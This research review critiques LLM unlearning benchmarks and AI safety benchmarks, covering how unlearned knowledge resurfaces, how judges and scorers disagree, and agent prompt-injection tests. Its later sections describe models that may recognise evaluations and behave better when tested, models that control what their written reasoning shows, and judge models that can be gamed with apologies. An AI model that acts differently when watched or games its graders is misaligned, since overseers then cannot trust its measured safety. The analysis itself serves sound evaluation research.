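*LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined 72 unlearning papers from 2024, taken from a public reading list. Of these, 82 percent evaluated their methods with separate sets of questions about the forgotten and the retained material. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31 percent, although both were new that year. Almost half the papers used at least one of the five most common benchmarks, and those papers received about 80 percent of the citations. The reading list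 may favour well-known work, so these shares are approximate.

The benchmarks' creators had urged caution. The WMDP paper warned that using WMDP alone might give "a false sense of model safety". Thaker and colleagues cite four papers that tested unlearning on nothing else, and report that most papers using these benchmarks treated them uncritically as measures of success.

### The case for one toolkit

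Results were not comparable even though researchers had concentrated on a few benchmarks. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers had implemented NPO, a popular method, differently for TOFU and for MUSE. Another method, RMU, was implemented only for WMDP, and a third, UNDIAL, had not been tried on any of the three benchmarks. Nobody could run MUSE's privacy tests on TOFU's data without writing new code. Researchers with a new method therefore tended to test it on whichever benchmark required the least work.

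OpenUnlearning puts the three benchmarks, nine methods and 16 metrics into one program, so researchers can write a new method once and run it on all three benchmarks. The program also includes *stress tests*, which alter an unlearned model to check whether the knowledge comes back. Three of the toolkit's seven authors had helped create TOFU, and the official code pages for TOFU and MUSE now direct users to the toolkit. By the time of the paper, people had downloaded the toolkit's models more than 20,000 times.

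The toolkit also fixes some faults in the original benchmarks. TOFU tests a model on the same questions it was trained on, so a method could succeed on that exact wording and fail on any other. Dorna and colleagues therefore used rephrased questions in their own experiments. They also generated more invented authors, because a membership inference attack needs similar texts that the model was not trained on.

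### Metrics tested on models with a known history

A common program makes scores comparable but not necessarily valid. Dorna and colleagues therefore tested 12 of the metrics on models whose training they controlled, a procedure called *meta-evaluation*. They used a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama and the TOFU task of forgetting 10 percent of the dataset's authors, which covers 400 questions.

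They began by training 30 models that had the knowledge and 30 that did not. The first group learned about the 20 authors from the original answers, rephrased answers or biographies. The second group trained on the remaining authors, either alone or with wrong answers or biographies of real celebrities added. This variety makes it harder for a metric to succeed by detecting a style of text instead of knowledge. The researchers trained on each of the six kinds of data at five learning rates and saved the model at two points in each run, so each group of 30 comes from only 15 training runs.

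A metric's *faithfulness* is its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it. Guessing gives 0.5. With 30 models in each group, there are 900 pairs. ROUGE had an AUC of 0.79, so it ordered about 711 of them correctly.

The next step used about 400 models that had gone through eight unlearning methods. For each metric, the researchers kept only the models that were still useful and that the metric classed as having forgotten. They then trained those models briefly on the forgotten material. A model that has really lost the knowledge should relearn it about as slowly as the retrained model does. If $m^a$ and $m^b$ are a metric's scores before and after, the robustness to relearning is

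$$R=\min\left(\frac{m^b_{\text{ret}}-m^a_{\text{ret}}}{m^b_{\text{unl}}-m^a_{\text{unl}}},\,1\right).$$

If the retrained model's score rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and an unlearned model's rises from 0.2 to 0.6, $R$ is 0.5. This suggests that the unlearned model still had some of the knowledge when it scored 0.2.

The other stress test was *quantisation*, which stores a model's parameters with less precision to save memory. Quantisation teaches the model nothing, so a metric's score should not rise. The measure of robustness is $Q=\min(m^a_{\text{unl}}/m^b_{\text{unl}},1)$. The paper prints this fraction upside down, which would reward a metric for rising, but its description makes the intended order clear.

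Dorna and colleagues combined the two robustness scores with a harmonic mean, and combined the result with faithfulness in the same way. The harmonic mean of $x$ and $y$ is $2xy/(x+y)$, and it stays low if either number is low. A metric that gave every model the same score would be perfectly robust and entirely useless, and this rule prevents it from ranking well. These are some of the results:

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning | Overall |
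|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact Memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a rephrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (LOSS) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Extraction Strength, the best metric overall, measures how much of an answer a model needs before it can complete the rest. If a model can finish a ten-word answer after the first three words, it scores 0.7. Exact Memorization is the share of words the model predicts correctly when it has all the preceding ones. Truth Ratio was the best at separating models that had the knowledge from models that didn't, but models with good Truth Ratio scores often relearned the material suspiciously fast. The membership inference attacks did badly under quantisation, which casts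 doubt on MUSE's privacy scores.

The result for Truth Ratio does not directly support TOFU's forget quality. Dorna and colleagues changed the formula so that a higher value always means more knowledge, and they did not test the way TOFU uses Truth Ratio to compare an unlearned model with a retrained one. None of the 60 models used to measure faithfulness had gone through unlearning, so a metric could separate them perfectly and still miss knowledge that an unlearning method had only hidden. The stress tests address that problem, but nobody knows the true state of the 400 models in them, and the robustness of different metrics was measured on different selections of those models. All the results also come from one small model and one benchmark, and Dorna and colleagues say the work needs extending to others.

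### A ranking that turns over

Dorna and colleagues then used the best metrics to rank eight unlearning methods. One of the oldest, GradDiff, trains a model to minimise

$$-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{F}[\ell]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{R}[\ell],$$

where $\ell$ is the usual penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are weights. The minus sign pushes the penalty up on the forget set, and the other term keeps it down on the retain set. Nothing limits how far the first term can push. NPO weakens the push for answers that have already become unlikely, and SimNPO is a simpler version of it. AltPO trains the model to prefer plausible invented answers, and RMU disrupts the model's internal processing of text on the unwanted subject.

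Each method received three scores. *Forgetting* combines four metrics of remaining knowledge, *privacy* measures how closely the model resembles the retrained one under membership inference attacks, and *utility* covers other knowledge and fluent writing. The recommended total is the harmonic mean of all three, but the paper's appendix also gives a ranking without privacy:

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three (rank) | Without privacy (rank) |
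|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 (1) | 0.49 (6) |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 (2) | 0.53 (5) |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 (4–6) | 0.76 (2) |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 (4–6) | 0.69 (4) |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 (8) | 0.87 (1) |
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

GradDiff goes from last place to first when privacy is left out, and SimNPO drops from first to sixth. The retrained model scores only 0.31 for forgetting, because even a model that never read about an author can predict some of the wording of an answer. A method that scores 0.97 has therefore gone far beyond the goal. Without the privacy score, nothing in the total penalises this, and six of the eight methods beat the model they are supposed to imitate. (The appendix gives the retrained model 0.58 in both rankings, but its forgetting and utility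 scores work out to 0.47.)

Tuning sharpened the contrast. The researchers ran 27 trials of each method with different settings and picked the best trial by forgetting and utility alone, because a developer in practice would not have the retrained model needed to measure privacy. This favored settings that caused excessive forgetting, which lowered a method's final ranking. Dorna and colleagues say that choosing the best way to rank methods was beyond the scope of their paper.

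### Harmless changes that undo the result

Thaker and colleagues tested how much the scores depend on keeping the two sets of questions apart, making only changes that an ordinary user might make by accident. In TOFU, they asked about a forgotten author and a retained author in the same message. A retrained model invents an answer about the forgotten author and answers correctly about the retained one. A model trained by preference optimisation to decline questions about forgotten authors replied that it wasn't sure it could help, so it failed on the retained author too. ECO, which uses a classifier to recognise forbidden questions, also did much worse on retained authors when questions were paired. Plain gradient ascent, which only makes the unwanted answers less likely, was hardly affected, though its answers about retained authors had been worse to begin with.

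For WMDP, they took the retained questions, which come from MMLU, and replaced a randomly chosen wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the material the models were supposed to forget. They removed questions where the new option might have been correct. The original model generally did slightly better after the change, since the new option was easy to rule out. The RMU-treated model's accuracy fell by 28 percent, which must mean percentage points, because it ended up close to guessing. RMU disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text, so a single term was probably enough to trigger the disruption in a harmless question. A version with extra training to make the forgetting more robust did even worse.

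They also nearly solved TOFU without changing a model. Almost every question or answer in TOFU contains an author's full name, so they used a filter that detected the forgotten names and returned an apology. It blocked 99.7 percent of the forbidden questions in the largest task and all of them in the smaller ones, and it left every retained answer intact. The one failure involved an answer that gave only a surname. The filter would fail TOFU's official comparison, because a retrained model guesses instead of apologising, but it would score very well in any paper that counted only right and wrong answers.

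ECO's results on WMDP depended on a heading that the shared, standard evaluation program puts above each question to name its subject. Many of the headings on retained questions contained the word "college", but no heading on a hazardous question did. For the first version of the ECO paper, the developers had trained their classifier on the benchmark's own questions, and it had learned to look for that word. Without the heading, its accuracy was 37 percent, worse than a coin toss.

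Thaker and colleagues tested only a few methods, so other methods may not fail in these ways. But their results show that a high score on separate questions is poor evidence of performance on questions that mix subjects, which real users often ask.

### More answers, and more places to look

Later critics kept the questions and looked at more of what the models produced. Most evaluations use *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most likely next word, so a question always gets the same answer. Deployed models usually choose partly at random. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured the chance that at least one of $k$ random answers reveals the forgotten fact. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers reveal it, their estimate is

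$$\text{leak@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

When only two of 200 samples reveal the fact, the estimate for $k=128$ is 87 percent. A test of a single answer would probably have missed the fact.

On TOFU, averaged over the questions, the results under the most random sampling were:

| Model | 1 answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.835 |
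| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| Retrained model | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that nearly all existing methods fail to forget, and they propose their own method, RULE, as a remedy. But the retrained model, which had never seen the answers, also "leaked" on 62 percent of questions, presumably because many can be guessed in 128 attempts. Unlearning methods should therefore be judged by their excess over that figure, which is about 12 points for NPO and 21 for GradDiff. BLUR-NPO, another variant of NPO, leaks less than the retrained model, and RULE leaks so much less that it no longer resembles a model that never saw the data. The same caution applies to WMDP's multiple-choice questions, where a model picking among four options at random would choose the right one at least once in eight attempts 90 percent of the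 time.

Cho and colleagues compared models' whole ranges of answers, using a measure called FADE. If $p_r$ and $p_u$ are the probabilities that the retrained and unlearned models assign to an answer $x$, then for each question

$$\text{FADE}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_r}\left[\log\frac{p_r(x)}{p_u(x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_u}\left[\log\frac{p_u(x)}{p_r(x)}\right].$$

They drew 100 answers from each model and measured each answer's probability under the other model. Two models that behave identically score 0. Training is partly random, so they also compared retrained models with one another to find the lowest score a method could realistically reach. None of the five methods they tried on TOFU came close to that score, and gradient ascent and GradDiff moved further from it as unlearning continued.

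Their examples show why. When they asked what an unknown author's father did for a living, retrained models guessed that he was a videographer, a dermatologist or an accountant. Unlearned models repeated one word, wrote gibberish or declined to answer. FADE scores all of these unlearned responses poorly, although gibberish reveals nothing about the author. It is therefore a good measure of resemblance to the retrained model but a poor measure of leakage.

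Cho and colleagues also found that TOFU's forget quality depends heavily on which correct answer the test uses. After gradient ascent on the smallest task, the logarithm of forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model could still recite original answers word for word. When they replaced the test's rephrased answers with the original ones, the logarithm was −31.05. Even −5.03 corresponds to a p-value of about one in 100,000, so the test still detected a clear difference from the retrained model, and it would be a mistake to treat the improvement as success.

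A model may also work as an *agent*, which searches for information and uses other programs before it replies. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) checks six parts of an agent's record: its written reasoning, its instructions to other programs, the results they returned, the documents it retrieved, its final answer and a summary written on request. A secret counts as leaked if it appears in any of them. In one case, a filter removed a date of birth from the final answer, but the date was still in the database's reply.

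When the secret was in the agent's instructions or its document store, the agent leaked it on 22 to 86 percent of queries, while tests like TOFU and MUSE detected no leakage. Those benchmarks measure only what a model has learned in training, and changing a model's parameters cannot delete a record from a database. Companies that certify a whole product by testing one component may therefore miss leaks from the others. How serious this gap is also depends on who can read the agent's record.

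The results for secrets stored in the model itself are a fairer test of unlearning. Yu and colleagues tried twenty published methods and found none that demonstrably removed the secret, and the best-ranked method varied by base model. They also checked whether each agent still worked, because a broken agent leaks nothing. In one control, they added a component that had never been trained on the secrets. It stopped the agent from following its required format on about 93 percent of queries, and measured leakage fell to zero.

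### What should count as unlearning

Yoon and colleagues think these disagreements persist because researchers use "unlearning" for different goals. They would reserve the word for matching a model retrained without a specified set of data. By that definition, TOFU tests unlearning if researchers use its retrained model, but several later papers left that model out and checked only whether the old answers had disappeared. MUSE compares its privacy score with a retrained model's but treats a lower ROUGE score as better, whatever the retrained model scores. WMDP specifies no training data to delete, so Yoon and colleagues say it measures how well a capability has been suppressed.

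They also think that tests of particular answers miss much of what training data does. Suppose a company trains a model on worked mathematical solutions it had no right to use, and the model becomes better at mathematics in general. The model could pass most current tests by refusing to repeat those solutions, but it would keep the skill. A model retrained without the solutions would lack that skill unless the remaining data taught it.

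Yoon and colleagues consider several objections. They agree that in many products it is enough for a model not to reveal something, but they would call that goal suppression or refusal. Because retraining a leading model is too expensive, they would accept a substitute, such as a smaller retraining study, if authors say what it can and cannot represent. Others would prefer to keep the broad term and add qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", which Yoon and colleagues accept if each label has its own standard of evidence.

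No single total can rank unlearning methods for two different goals, because a result that is good for one can be bad for the other. RULE's leakage of 4 percent after 128 attempts is excellent if the goal is to keep a fact from users, but it is a large error if the goal is to match a retrained model that would guess the answer 62 percent of the time. The retrained model may be the wrong target for hazardous knowledge, because dangerous facts are often scattered through ordinary textbooks, and a model trained without a few chosen documents could still know them.

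### Whether the toolkit spread the faults

The concentration on a few benchmarks came before the toolkit, since Thaker and colleagues' papers date from 2024 and OpenUnlearning came out in March 2025. But the toolkit carried over the design they had criticised, with separate questions about forgotten and retained material. Dorna and colleagues cite this criticism among their limitations and say they hope to address it in the toolkit.

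Researchers can adopt a common suite but use only part of it. In the later paper *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) say that they follow OpenUnlearning on TOFU, but their total combines only forgetting and utility, leaving out privacy. SimNPO, the winner under the full rule, had the lowest total of the five existing methods they compared on the same small model and task. Leaving out privacy was not the only difference, since GradDiff's total was 0.52, compared with 0.87 in Dorna and colleagues' ranking without privacy. In Li, Wang and colleagues' results, the retrained model also beat every method, with a score of 0.64. As with BLEU, scores from two papers that cite the same tool may not be comparable.

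Leaving out privacy is understandable because it is the hardest part to measure. Measuring it requires a retrained model and unseen texts of the same kind, which are available for TOFU but not for most real deletion requests. Researchers are therefore most likely to keep the metrics that are easy to compute, which on their own reward excessive forgetting. One paper cannot show how often this happens.

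The same paper also used TOFU to expose faults in its metrics. After gradient ascent, a model answered a question by repeating the word "always" and received perfect forgetting scores on three metrics. When asked which language an author wrote in, a model treated with NPO correctly replied "She mainly writes in English", but its ROUGE score was only 0.20 because the original answer was longer and worded differently. Li and colleagues therefore added a language model to judge whether answers were natural and whether they still revealed the original content. Their method is now part of the toolkit. Yu and colleagues likewise used the toolkit's code for many of the methods that failed on K-Bench.

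So far, the toolkit has done more to expose faults than to spread them. Its most useful contribution may be the more than 450 models that Dorna and colleagues published. Unlike the inventor of a new translation metric, anyone with a better unlearning metric can use these models to rescore eight methods without training them again. This removes one good excuse for keeping a bad metric, at least for small models and data about invented authors. Researchers can still leave out the result, as has already happened in the toolkit's own history with a score that would have changed the ranking.

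## Safety benchmarks: whether they agree, and how they differ from translation metrics

Unlearning researchers converged on two main tests within a year, but the wider field of AI safety evaluation has hundreds of tests and no comparable standard. Companies report some of their safety scores in *system cards*, the documents that accompany new models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) lists which of 56 benchmarks appeared in 11 model releases between April 2025 and March 2026. Eight releases included the general-knowledge test MMLU or a harder version of it. The most common safety benchmark, the social-bias test BBQ, appeared in three, and WMDP appeared in one. The list leaves out tests that companies wrote for themselves. Companies may do much more safety testing than the list shows, but outsiders can't use private tests to compare models from different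 companies.

### Two hundred ways to test safety

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Only 38 percent based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. In 68 percent, the model responds to a single message, although people also use models for long conversations and multi-step tasks. And 81 percent test only for known risks with prepared triggers, such as a fixed list of *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training.

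Seventy-nine percent of the benchmarks rely mainly on the share of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish serious harms from milder ones, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Under simple pass-or-fail scoring, an insulting joke and a usable recipe for poison can each count as one failure. The reviewers classified the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative, but the overall pattern would hold even if many of the classifications were wrong.

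### Rankings that ought to match

Two tests that measure the same quality should rank models in much the same order. Desai and colleagues checked this by running 53 models on their 56 benchmarks. They sorted the 39 safety benchmarks into seven groups, including refusal, bias and privacy, and the 17 capability benchmarks into four, including reasoning and knowledge. They then dropped eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores were almost the same and four because the results depended too much on the format of the answers.

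They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s places in two rankings of $n$ models, and there are no ties, then

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Like Kendall's $\tau$, Spearman's $\rho$ runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If two tests rank five models the same way, except that the top two are swapped with each other and so are the bottom two, $\rho$ is 0.8.

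Benchmarks in the same capability group had an average correlation 0.29 higher than benchmarks in the same safety group. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. The gap in average correlation between capability and safety was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among newer ones, so the disagreement doesn't come only from old, weak models.

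The researchers also compared individual answers. They assumed that the chance of model $m$ answering item $i$ correctly depends on the model's ability $\theta_m$ and the item's difficulty $b_i$:

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-b_i)}}.$$

For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers tried to predict answers they had set aside, first using one ability score per model and then using a separate score for each benchmark. If both benchmarks measure the same thing, the second score should improve the predictions only slightly. It raised the AUC by 0.012 for pairs in the same capability group and by 0.032 for pairs in the same safety group.

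The largest increase, 0.062, came from pairing tests of refusal, which check whether a model declines harmful requests, with tests of *over-refusal*, which check whether it also declines harmless ones. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42. This disagreement is useful because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score for refusal, much as System B scored 90 percent by calling every message routine, but it would fail a test of over-refusal.

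Other disagreements are harder to interpret. Two bias benchmarks may rank models differently because one of them is poor, or because "bias" covers several unrelated behaviors. Desai and colleagues say their method can't distinguish between these explanations, but they found that a benchmark's design affects its rankings. Gender-bias and racial-bias scores from the same benchmark agreed much more closely than gender-bias scores from two different benchmarks, by 0.72 on average.

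The scoring method mattered too. Desai and colleagues tried to predict the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they shared a subject and whether they both used a language model as judge. The coefficient was 0.53 for shared scoring and −0.06 for shared subject. When they divided scoring methods into three kinds instead of two, shared subject helped, but only about half as much as shared scoring. Many of the benchmarks with machine judges are about refusal or over-refusal, so the two influences are hard to separate completely.

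### The same answers under different judges

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the influences by experiment. They chose five benchmarks that all take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. Each has a set of prompts and a *scorer*, which consists of a judge model, its instructions and a threshold. The scorers have very different ideas of an unsafe answer:

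| Benchmark | What the scorer looks for | Average result on its own prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | any real answer to the question | 97% unsafe |
| HarmEval | an ethical concern | 57% unsafe |
| JailbreakBench | specific harmful details | 20% unsafe |
| StrongREJECT | a specific, convincing answer | 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| HEx-PHI | the degree to which the answer violates policy | 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 |

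Khan and Hadfield-Menell had 13 open-source models answer every prompt once, then ran all five scorers on each answer, so any difference in the scorers' results on the same prompts came from the scoring. ForbiddenQuestions' own scorer rated nearly 100 percent of the answers to that benchmark's prompts unsafe, compared with about 45 percent for StrongREJECT's scorer and 12 percent for JailbreakBench's.

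For a typical model, unsafe rates had a standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points when the scorer changed and 9.9 points when the prompts changed. The scorer mattered more for eight of the 13 models, with a p-value of 0.05, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. The evidence that scorers matter a great deal is much stronger than the evidence that they matter more than prompts.

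Under every combination, Google's Gemma 2 ranked among the three safest models, and two models deliberately altered to remove their refusals ranked among the four least safe. But the rank of a model adapted for finance varied across nine of the 13 places, depending on the combination. As with BLEU, it is easy to use the tests to identify a terrible system but not to pick the better of two ordinary ones, which is usually what a buyer needs to do.

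Agreement also depended on the type of harm. For each of ten categories, Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared two average correlations. The first measures how similarly different benchmarks rank models on that category. The second measures how similarly a single benchmark ranks models on that category and on its other categories. If the benchmarks measure the category, the first should be higher.

| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
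|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Physical harm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Only four of the ten categories passed, all narrowly. Fraud and malware have fairly concrete signs that most scorers recognise, but privacy violations don't. If someone asks how surveillance cameras can reveal private information, some scorers penalise any substantial explanation, while others penalise only usable instructions. The researchers matched categories by their labels, so two "privacy" sections may also have contained quite different questions.

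### Four tests for agents

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues audited four benchmarks for agents in July 2026. R-Judge has a model read records of agents' actions and label each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys hostile instructions hidden in the material it works with. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful multi-step tasks.

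R-Judge's main score is $F_1$, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records the model finds). A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1, and its precision is just the share of unsafe records, $\pi$. On R-Judge, $\pi$ is 0.527, so the program scores

$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}=\frac{1.054}{1.527}\approx 0.690.$$

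Five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower than this program, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. $F_1$ is known to behave this way, and anyone could have calculated the program's score before the benchmark's release. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the program only 0.5.

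R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm ranked the same 18 models quite differently. A small Llama model was the safest on AgentHarm, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4 percent of the harmless records as harmless, fewer than any other model. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well because it can't complete the tasks. Wang and colleagues had expected the rankings to differ, since the benchmarks test different behaviour, and they don't regard the disagreement as proof that any of the benchmarks is invalid. They conclude that nobody should substitute one of these scores for another when choosing a model.

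Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.02) between R-Judge and AgentHarm across 18 models. Their first seven models had suggested a trade-off, with a correlation of −0.64. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Khan and Hadfield-Menell had only 13 models, so their exact correlations deserve similar caution.

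Safety tests can still agree when they measure the same behaviour. AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test both measure whether models comply with harmful requests, and their scores had a correlation of 0.72 after controlling for general knowledge. The margin of error is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, but the correlation is higher than those among safety tests that measure different behaviours.

### Safety scores that follow capability

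If safety benchmarks agree, it might be because they all measure general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues found that model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a general capability score. A company's next model will probably score higher on such a benchmark even if nobody has worked on its safety. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress.

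BBQ may have this problem. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may have a bias about men and women, or it may reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that the average correlation of BBQ's accuracy score with reasoning tests was 0.15 higher than with other bias tests. BBQ also has a separate bias score, but companies more often report accuracy. BBQ, the public safety benchmark that recurs most often in their list, may therefore be largely a reasoning test.

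Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, so its low score doesn't show that it lacked the knowledge the benchmark tests.

Safety tests differ in how closely their scores track general knowledge. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between MMLU scores and balanced accuracy on R-Judge, but almost none between general knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks in their first group of models. They also measured how often models avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. More knowledgeable models tended to do worse on this measure, with a correlation of −0.44 among 21 models, though it weakened to −0.16 among 40.

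A correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety test is bad. Recognising a dangerous situation takes understanding, so a more capable model may be safer in that respect. Researchers can check a test by comparing equally capable models to see whether their scores still differ, and whether those differences match anything outside the test. AgentHarm has passed a limited version of this check. To pass, BBQ's accuracy score would need to predict which models treat real people in a biased way, among models that reason equally well.

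### What the disagreement supports

Supporters of a common standard can point out that when scorers disagree, companies have too much choice in which results to report. Given the same models' answers to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, one developer could report that nearly all were unsafe and another that 12 percent were. Neither would be lying, but readers who saw only the percentages would draw opposite conclusions. A shared scorer would make such results comparable, much as SacreBLEU did for BLEU scores.

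But standardising now could fix the wrong measure in place. If reviewers and customers had all demanded BBQ's accuracy score, companies could have raised it by improving their models' reasoning, and the higher scores would have looked like steady progress against bias. Lotfi and colleagues warned of this danger, that an early benchmark could entrench one definition of safety. There was some evidence for BLEU, which ranked similar translation systems roughly as people did, but most safety benchmarks have no comparable record. The studies by Desai, Khan and Wang also needed several rival tests to expose these problems.

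The case for a standard is therefore strongest for fraud and malware, where tests already agree and a common scorer would remove needless variation with few drawbacks. For privacy or hate speech, a common scorer would mostly hide a dispute about what counts as harm. Developers could agree to publish the exact prompts, judge and threshold behind every score without settling that dispute.

### Where the comparison with translation breaks down

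When Shy-hunyuan-MT won WMT's automatic ranking in 2025, people read its translations and found that several rivals were better. Safety researchers can only partly check their benchmarks this way. An expert can judge whether a model's answer contains working instructions for a weapon, but not whether the answer will lead to an attack. Some of the harms that worry researchers most are rare or have never happened, so there are few or no real cases to compare with benchmark scores.

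Rare failures need very large tests. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A model with a perfect score on 1,000 prompts could still fail about 0.3 percent of the time, or 3,000 times per million requests. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take about three million prompts without a failure. Those prompts would also have to be a fair sample of real use, and most safety prompts are deliberately unusual.

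It is also hard to judge harm from a failure rate without knowing how people use the model. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 84.8 percent of those for sexual content. In a large collection of real chats, these subjects made up 0.05 and 5.93 percent of requests, respectively. The expected numbers of unrefused requests are therefore about 1 and 900 in every 100,000. The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, but that figure doesn't follow from its own formula. The failure rate is about seven times higher for sexual content than for self-harm, but the expected number of unrefused requests is about 800 times higher. This calculation still ignores severity, and one bad answer about self-harm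 could matter more than hundreds about sexual content.

Greater capability usually makes a translation system better, but it can make a model less safe. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues point out that GPT-5 writes far better than GPT-2 but might count as less safe, because it could help with designing a weapon and GPT-2 couldn't. A safety benchmark therefore has to reflect a judgement about which abilities are dangerous and which users make them so.

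Another difference is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate $t$ when it suspects a test and at rate $u$ when it doesn't, and suspects a share $a$ of tests. The measured rate is

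$$m = a\,t+(1-a)\,u.$$

If $a$ is 0.96, $t$ is zero and $u$ is 10 percent, evaluators will measure a rate of 0.4 percent. The institute's figure doesn't show that any model behaves like this, since a model can suspect a test and act no differently. But if suspicion did change behaviour, a score could be this misleading. Writing new questions, the usual remedy for contamination, wouldn't help, because a model can recognise a new test as a test. The institute also found that recent models can better control what their written reasoning shows when asked to, so the absence of any mention of a test is now weaker evidence that a model didn't suspect one.

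A translation system could in principle translate better in a contest than in ordinary use, but its users would soon notice the poor translations and could compare them with the contest results. Rare and serious misbehaviour, by contrast, might not become clear until it causes harm.

Safety scores also have a different audience. Researchers used BLEU mainly to persuade other researchers, who could in theory rerun the systems. Companies also use safety scores to reassure customers, the public and governments, and some laws now call for safety evaluations. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues warn that good scores can create a false sense of security. A company that does well on a test has little reason to look for flaws in the test, and most of the company's audience can't look for them. OpenAI audited and abandoned SWE-bench Verified, but that benchmark tests programming skill, and nobody relied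 on it as evidence that a model was safe to release.

Safety benchmarks increasingly use language models as judges, and these judges have biases that developers can exploit. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite an experiment in which adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted a judge's preferences by up to 98 percent. Training a model against such a judge could make it apologize more without making it safer, just as training on learned metrics produced translations that scored better than people thought they deserved. The mistake would be harder to discover in safety research than in translation.

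### Perplexity as a common limit

In late 2026, two leading AI companies disagreed publicly about using one number to limit how capable their models become. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare models by *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. If a text consists of tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$, the model's loss and perplexity are

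$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}),\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{L}.$$

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers measure perplexity after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Under the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Constantin reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, followed on November 30 with a call for agreed limits and safeguards before each increase.

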